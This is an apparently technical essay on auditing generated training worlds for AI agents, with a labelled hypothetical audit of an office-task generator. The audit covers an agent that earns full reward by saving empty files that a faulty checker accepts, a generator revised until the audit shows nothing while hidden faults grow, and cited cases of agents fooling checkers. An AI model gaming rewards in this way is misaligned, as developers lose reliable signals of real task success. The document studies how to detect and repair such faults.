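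Listing every outcome is practical only in small worlds. If ten facts about a world can each be true or false, it has at most 1,024 states, and a program can visit them all. With 40 such facts, there could be about a trillion states, so the program has to sample them.

Solvability is easy to overestimate or underestimate. AutoEnv's checking program for a world based on Connect Four confirms that the board has the right size, that a column is open and that moves remain, but these checks don't show that the agent can beat its opponent. In one memory game, o3 scored 10 per cent and the other six models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored zero. An auditor who had tried only those six might have discarded a world that an agent could solve. The solvability facet should therefore have the values "solved", "shown to be impossible" and "unknown".

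A text simulator has no program to inspect, but the auditor can still reset it, run the same tests and record the replies. A language model writes the replies, so they may change from one run to the next. The auditor can repeat each test several times and record, as a separate facet, the share of runs in which the same action has the same result. A saved file should be there every time, but a simulated web search may reasonably return different pages, so a low share isn't always a fault.

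### Video worlds

Video worlds such as Genie's provide even less to inspect. Their records contain only frames and actions, and perhaps the prompt that started the world. An auditor can embed the frames directly, or have a model caption each clip and embed the captions.

Captions fit easily into Clio's design. People can read them, and the auditor can ask a specific question, such as whether any object passed through another. But a caption leaves out most of what is on screen. "The agent walks through a kitchen" is still accurate if a cup briefly disappears from a table. The captioning model may also describe what is typical of such a scene instead of what the video shows.

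Video embeddings might group clips that share a visual glitch no caption mentions. But they might also group clips by lighting, colour or style, and put two copies of the same fault far apart because one happens in a forest and the other in an office. Some methods also lose the order of events. If the pipeline averages the embeddings of the frames, a clip in which a cup vanishes halfway through can get the same embedding as one in which the cup appears.

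WorldAuditBench doesn't measure the accuracy of either approach, but its recorded explorations indicate how much a model can miss. Human raters judged that 34.7 per cent of the recordings revealed the planted fault. GPT-6 Astra identified the fault in only about 47 per cent of those, even though it was given the type of fault to look for. A general caption would probably mention fewer of these faults. The gradual drift of a learned video world may also be harder to notice than the benchmark's faults, which were planted in worlds running on ordinary game engines.

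Sampling frames makes short faults easy to miss. The recordings contain one frame every half second. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second, so the same method would discard 11 of every 12. A flicker lasting a tenth of a second would have a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

Faults that develop over time need a different kind of record. If an object disappears while the agent looks away, the views before and after each look normal. The pipeline could find moments when the agent returns to a place and pair the earlier and later views in one record. A model would then identify what changed and assess whether anything the agent did could explain it. Jiang and colleagues credit a tool for retrieving earlier frames with substantially improving their exploring agents' results. Even so, no model found more than 12.5 per cent of the temporal faults, so an auditor should test this method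 on deliberately planted vanishing objects before relying on it.

To get enough pairs, the auditor can have an agent look at a spot, turn away for a set time and turn back. Repeating this with 5, 30 and 60 seconds turned away would show how long the world stays consistent. In a learned world, turning left and then right by the same amount may not restore the exact view, so the auditor should check for missing or altered objects and ignore small shifts in position.

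### Every episode depends on the agent

Because a learned simulator generates a drawer's contents only when the agent opens it, an audit of its episodes examines a joint product of the generator and the agent. The probability of an episode makes this explicit:

P(episode) = P(o₁) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × g(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

Here o₁ is the first observation, and hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action, and the generator g gives the probability of each resulting observation. Changing either one changes the mix of episodes.

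Suppose a simulator loses the contents of a drawer half the time an agent opens it. An untrained agent opens the drawer in 2 per cent of episodes, so the fault appears in 1 per cent of them. After some training, the agent opens it in 40 per cent of episodes, and the fault appears in 20 per cent. An auditor who compared the two sets of episodes might conclude that the generator had become much worse, although it hadn't changed.

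Counting faults per opportunity avoids this mistake. The drawer fails half the times an agent opens it, both before and after training. If no agent has opened it, the pipeline should record "not tested" rather than "no fault". It therefore has to track how often an agent could have exposed each fault, which is simple when the agent has to open a drawer and harder when it has to notice that a wall has changed colour.

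The choice of explorer makes a large difference even in worlds with fixed contents. In WorldAuditBench, GPT-6 Astra reached a position where it could see the planted fault in 91.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.4 per cent for the small game-playing model. An audit based only on the small model's episodes could not have found about half of the faults.

An auditor checking the training data should read the trained agent's own episodes, because a fault that the agent never meets can't affect its training. An auditor deciding whether to keep using a generator should add episodes from other agents, because the trained agent may soon explore parts of the environment that it now ignores. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they built their ability profiles. They took half of the runs from a small model and half from a much stronger one, so that the profiles would reflect both failures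 and successful strategies.

To compare two generators, the auditor has to keep the agent fixed, either by running the same version of it in both or by replaying a short list of actions. Long replays don't work well in learned worlds because the scenes soon diverge, so the agent may be told to open a door that isn't there.

Each record should also name the agent that produced it and give the agent's stage of training. The auditor can then put all the episodes on one map to look for faults, but leave out those from the extra explorers when estimating what the training set contains.

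## A worked audit of 100,000 generated episodes

This audit is hypothetical, and so are its generator, its episodes and their counts. Only the results credited to named papers are real.

A developer has a generator of office-software tasks, now in version 5. It makes each world from an invented theme, without customer data, and has produced 125,000 worlds. An agent is training in them by reinforcement learning. An auditor wants to know what the agent is learning from, and starts from Clio's design.

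| Stage in Clio | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Changed | Training compares attempts at the same world, so the auditor keeps them together |
| Standard transcript format | Changed | Commands and their results make up most of an episode |
| Screener | Kept | It can select episodes for a follow-up question |
| Facets | Changed | The training log supplies exact rewards and lengths |
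| Ban on names in summaries | Dropped | Repeated names can reveal repeated worlds |
| Embedding and k-means | Kept | They give every episode a place in the overview |
| Cluster labels | Changed | The model also lists members that don't fit |
| Minimum cluster size | Dropped | A small cluster may contain a fault |
| Privacy check on labels | Dropped | The worlds contain no real people |
| Hierarchy | Kept | It helps the auditor navigate the clusters |
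| Map and overlays | Changed | Colours show reward, theme and training exposure |
| Traces | Kept | The auditor can open any episode |

### Following 400 faulty episodes

The auditor picks 12,500 worlds at random and takes the agent's latest eight attempts at each from the training log, which gives 100,000 episodes. Fifty of these worlds have a fault that nobody knows about. The agent has to save a file, such as an exported chart or a completed form, and the checker accepts it even if it's empty. These worlds account for 400 of the episodes. In 240 of them, the agent saved an empty file and got full reward. In 120 it did the work and got full reward, and in 40 it saved no file and got no reward.

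A program copies exact facets from the log, including the reward, the number of steps, the theme and how often the trainer has used the world. The log doesn't include the size of saved files. A language model then answers two questions about each episode: what the agent had to do, and how it got its reward or why it got none. For 150 of the 240 empty files, the answer about the reward mentions that the file was empty. For the other 90, it only repeats the agent's claim to have finished the document.

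The auditor clusters the answers to each question separately, with k = 1,000. Clustering by task doesn't reveal the fault, because the 400 affected episodes are spread across 34 clusters about charts, forms and exports, and make up at most a sixth of any of them. Clustering by how the agent got its reward works better, and puts 132 of the 150 informative summaries in one cluster of 165. The other 33 summaries in that cluster come from five worlds where the task was to produce a blank template, so an empty file was correct.

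The labelling model reads 50 summaries from this cluster, about 40 of them from faulty worlds, and names it "Save an empty file under the requested name". One level up, the cluster is merged into "Create and export documents" and no longer appears separately, so the auditor works from the base clusters and sorts them by the exact facets. This one stands out because the agent got full reward in every episode after an average of four steps, compared with 31 across the whole sample.

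The auditor has processed 100,000 episodes from version 4 in the same way and compares the two versions using the density difference from Zhong and colleagues' system. The comparison also fails to reveal the fault, because version 4 had it too. The cluster contains 158 episodes from version 4 and 165 from version 5. The largest difference is in calendar tasks, which rose from 6 to 18 per cent of all episodes. An auditor who relied on the comparison alone would have reported the increase in calendar tasks and overlooked the empty files. The comparison does show that going back to version 4 wouldn't fix the fault.

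The auditor opens 20 random episodes from the cluster. Sixteen come from worlds with the faulty checker, and four from worlds that asked for a blank template. To find out how many worlds are affected, the auditor writes an agent that only saves an empty file under the requested name, and runs it in all 12,500 worlds. It gets full reward in 55 of them, the five template worlds and the 50 faulty ones.

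The cluster contained only 132 of the 400 episodes, so its size would have been a poor estimate of how common the fault was. The auditor could still use it to decide which lazy agent to write.

The faulty worlds come from 46 different themes, so the fault probably lies in the generator rather than in any one seed. The auditor confirms this by reading the generator's code. Whenever a task includes the words "save as", the generator writes a checker that tests only whether the file exists. The auditor then runs the lazy agent in every world in the pool and finds 512 faulty ones, excluding the blank templates.

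### Weighting clusters by training exposure

Before deciding what to do, the auditor needs to know how much each type of episode affects the agent. A study of how people use Claude can count each conversation once, because it happened once. A trainer may use one world a hundred times and another only once, so a cluster's share of the episodes in the sample can differ greatly from its share of the training. This share, the cluster's exposure, can be measured in tokens:

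exposure of type j = nⱼdⱼℓⱼ / Σᵢ nᵢdᵢℓᵢ,

where n is the number of episodes of a type in the sample, d is how often the trainer draws its worlds, and ℓ is the average length of an episode. Suppose one type of task, reconciling two ledgers, makes up 1 per cent of episodes, but the trainer draws it five times as often as ordinary tasks and its episodes are four times as long.

| Type | Share of episodes | Relative draws | Relative length | Share of training tokens |
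|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile two ledgers | 1% | 5 | 4 | 16.8% |
| Checker accepts an empty file | 0.4% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 98.6% | 1 | 1 | 83.0% |

The ledger tasks contain about 17 per cent of the tokens, so a fault in them would deserve attention even if it looked rare on the map.

The auditor should count only tokens the agent wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that trainers usually exclude the environment's responses from the calculation that updates the model. An episode in which the agent reads a 50,000-token document and writes 500 tokens therefore trains the model on only 500 tokens.

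How much length matters also depends on the training method. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) average over the tokens in each episode before averaging over episodes, so a long episode counts no more than a short one. The ledger tasks would then have a weight of 5 out of 104, or about 4.8 per cent. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Checking the Checkers*, drops this adjustment for length, which brings the weight back towards 17 per cent.

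### Why the trainer uses some episodes more than others

When a trainer draws some worlds more often than others, the cause is often a curriculum, a schedule that adjusts the tasks as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues gave their agent text hints at first and removed them in stages. In each environment, the trainer uses the current stage with a fixed probability and divides the rest among earlier stages, with exponentially less weight on older ones. If the current stage gets 60 per cent and each earlier stage gets half the weight of the one after it, an agent at stage 3 gets about 23 per cent of its practice from stage 2, 11 per cent from stage 1 and 6 per cent from stage 0. An auditor who counted the stages equally would badly overestimate the influence of the oldest episodes.

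*GenEnv* (2025) trains the simulator to propose tasks that the agent solves at close to a target rate. It gives a mathematical argument that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. As the agent improves, the simulator moves on to other tasks, so last month's exposure figures may no longer apply.

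Some episodes don't change the model at all. Many developers train agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The software then sets the advantages to zero, and the rewards in that group contribute no gradient.

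If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts has a probability of

p^G + (1 − p)^G

of being unanimous. With eight attempts, this is less than 1 per cent when p is 0.5 but 43 per cent when p is 0.9. In a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8 per cent of training steps produced such groups. The figure rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends logging it from the first step.

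Some methods devote more of the training to the remaining groups, which come from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a method called DAPO, which discards unanimous groups after the attempts have finished and fills the batch with new prompts. GRESO predicts which prompts will produce unanimous groups and skips them before any attempt begins.

An auditor can allow for this by multiplying a cluster's exposure by the fraction of its groups with mixed rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this fraction for a whole training set, but it's just as easy to calculate for a cluster. The adjusted exposure still leaves out signals other than the reward. For example, Yao and colleagues subtract a small penalty after calculating the advantages if the agent repeats itself, so a repetitive attempt can affect training even when every attempt in its group gets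 the same reward.

In the office audit, 30 of the 50 faulty groups got full reward on all eight attempts, so their rewards currently have no effect on the gradient. But earlier training may have taught the agent to save empty files, which would explain why it now succeeds every time. Auditors should therefore add up exposure from the start of training, because looking only at the current gradient would give the fault less weight the more thoroughly the agent had learned it.

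The other 20 groups still reinforce the shortcut. Suppose that in each one, the agent saved an empty file four times, did the work twice and saved nothing twice. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six rewarded attempts has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two failures has −1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces an attempt that saved an empty file as much as one that did the work.

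Some developers train only on successful runs. Aggarwal and colleagues had a strong model attempt about 10,000 tasks, then used roughly 2,000 successful runs to train a smaller model. Any run that the checker wrongly accepted would have had as much weight in this training as a real success.

### What the developer can do about a finding

The developer of a generator can remove or repair worlds, generate new ones, or change how often the trainer uses them, whereas Anthropic can close an abusive account but can't change what its users have already written.

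Removal stops the damage at once, and some evidence suggests it can improve training. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the instructions, checker and set-up files of 14,399 generated worlds for agents that work on the command line. It rated 35.8 per cent as clean and 40.4 per cent as having a checker too weak to tell whether the agent had solved the task. The team also removed worlds that a strong agent failed to solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. Reinforcement learning on this smaller set produced gains that were on average 106 per cent larger on one benchmark and 30 per cent larger on another. They also used the penalty for repetition, so removal may not account for the whole improvement.

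But removing faulty worlds also changes what the agent practises. *GRADUS* (2026), which generates tasks within an existing environment, warns that checking tasks acts as a "hidden curriculum selector". Tasks that combine many rules are more likely to contain a mistake, so the checks remove a disproportionate number of difficult ones. Removing the 512 faulty worlds from the office pool would stop the agent learning the shortcut there, but it would also remove a quarter of the worlds in which the agent has to export a file.

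Reweighting is a good response to the calendar tasks, which work properly but have become too common, because the developer can draw them less often. Reweighting wouldn't fix the faulty checker, since the trainer would still reward empty files, only less often.

To repair the environments, the developer keeps the worlds and rewrites the checker so that it opens each file and compares the contents with the task's data. Because the developer archived the files, it can rescore the 400 episodes without rerunning the agent. The number with full reward falls from 360 to 120. In the mixed groups, honest work now has an advantage of +1.73 and an empty file has −0.58, so training in these worlds now favors honest work where it previously favored empty files. Most of the unanimous groups now contain both successes and failures, so they affect training again.

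Repairs can introduce new faults. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which 61.9 per cent of replacement tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the known correct solution. The developer should therefore try each new checker on good and bad files. *Gaia2* describes a similar test, which altered known correct runs in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. It also reports that an agent learned to fool the checker, and that adding a general check on style was enough to prevent this in later experiments.

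Besides repairing the existing checkers, the developer has to change the rule for "save as" tasks so that the generator stops writing faulty ones. The developer can then generate new worlds from the same themes. At AutoEnv's average cost of $4.12 per world, replacing all 512 would cost about $2,100. The new worlds would need their own audit, because a change to the generator can affect tasks that previously worked.

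In this case, the developer should stop using the faulty worlds immediately, repair their checkers, correct the generator and then return the worlds to training. The agent may keep its habit for some time. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, using a trusted checker on every second training step prevented collapse, but the model kept producing the text that had fooled the original checker. If the habit persists, the developer may have to restore a copy of the agent saved before it learned the shortcut.

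### Tuning a generator against its own audit

Suppose the team decides to keep revising the generator until the audit finds nothing. Version 5 also has 40 worlds in the sample with a fault that the audit can't detect. The checkers in these worlds accept a report with the right headings and made-up figures. The summariser describes these reports as finished, and the lazy agent doesn't expose the fault because the checkers reject its empty file for having no headings.

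The team instructs the generator to write checkers that reject empty files and to rewrite the 50 checkers that the audit found. In 20 worlds, the new checker compares the file's contents with the data. In the other 30, it checks only that the file contains some text, so a page with only a title gets full reward. The summariser describes this page as the requested document. The lazy agent, which submits an empty file, now fails everywhere except in the template worlds.

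| Faulty worlds in the sample | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the audit | 50 | 0 |
| Invisible to the audit | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 70 |

Version 6 is better than version 5, but the audit makes it look perfect, and the number of hidden faults has risen by 30. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the team keeps any change that reduces the number of findings, and a change can do that by removing a fault or by making it harder to detect. The risk is probably greater when a model revises the generator automatically and is rewarded based on the audit, because it can try far more changes than a person can.

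Developers already feed audit results back into generation. Aggarwal and colleagues' creation agent starts with the quality checklists, corrects what the audit finds, and saves notes for later builds. This is a sensible way to remove known problems, but the more closely the agent works to the checklists, the less a passing result reveals about problems they don't cover.

Experiments on language models used as checkers show that faults can survive this kind of correction. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a checker to reject short texts that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. The researchers then searched again and found new texts that the improved checkers accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

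A clean rating is also weaker evidence than a defective one. Yao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 120 of their worlds without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings. Claude agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. Fifteen worlds are too few for a precise estimate, and neither model is always right, but the team concludes that it may have overestimated the share of clean worlds.

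### Held-back checks and random reading

The developer can hide some checks from the people and models that revise the generator. A separate auditor might use a stricter checker, planted records of unfamiliar faults, and several new lazy agents. One agent could write only a title, and another could fill a report with made-up figures. The generator's team would learn the overall failure rate but not which worlds failed or why.

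In the example, the ordinary audit finds no faulty worlds in version 6, but the agent that writes only a title gets full reward in 30. The gap shows that the generator has improved more on the audit's tests than in general. Once the team uses this result to revise the generator, the title test is no longer held back, and the auditor needs a new one for the next version. Even good held-back checks cover only the faults that somebody thought of. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* makes the same point about its own stricter checker, whose zero rate of wrongly accepted answers applies only to the cases tested.

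People should therefore also read worlds chosen at random. If 70 of the 12,500 worlds are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about an 81 per cent chance of including at least one. Reading the sample would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The readers should see the task, the checker and an episode, but not the cluster label, because a label like "Create and export documents" might reassure them. Even if they recognise every fault they see and find none, up to about 1 per cent of the worlds could still be faulty. They should also read a second sample drawn in proportion to training exposure, so that types like the ledger tasks get enough attention.

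The developer can also test whether the agent is really improving. *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting a trusted reward alongside the one used in training. For the office agent, the trusted reward could come from 200 hand-checked worlds that the trainer never uses. If the training reward keeps rising while the score in these worlds stays flat, the agent may be exploiting a fault that the audit missed, and the developer should look for it before training further.
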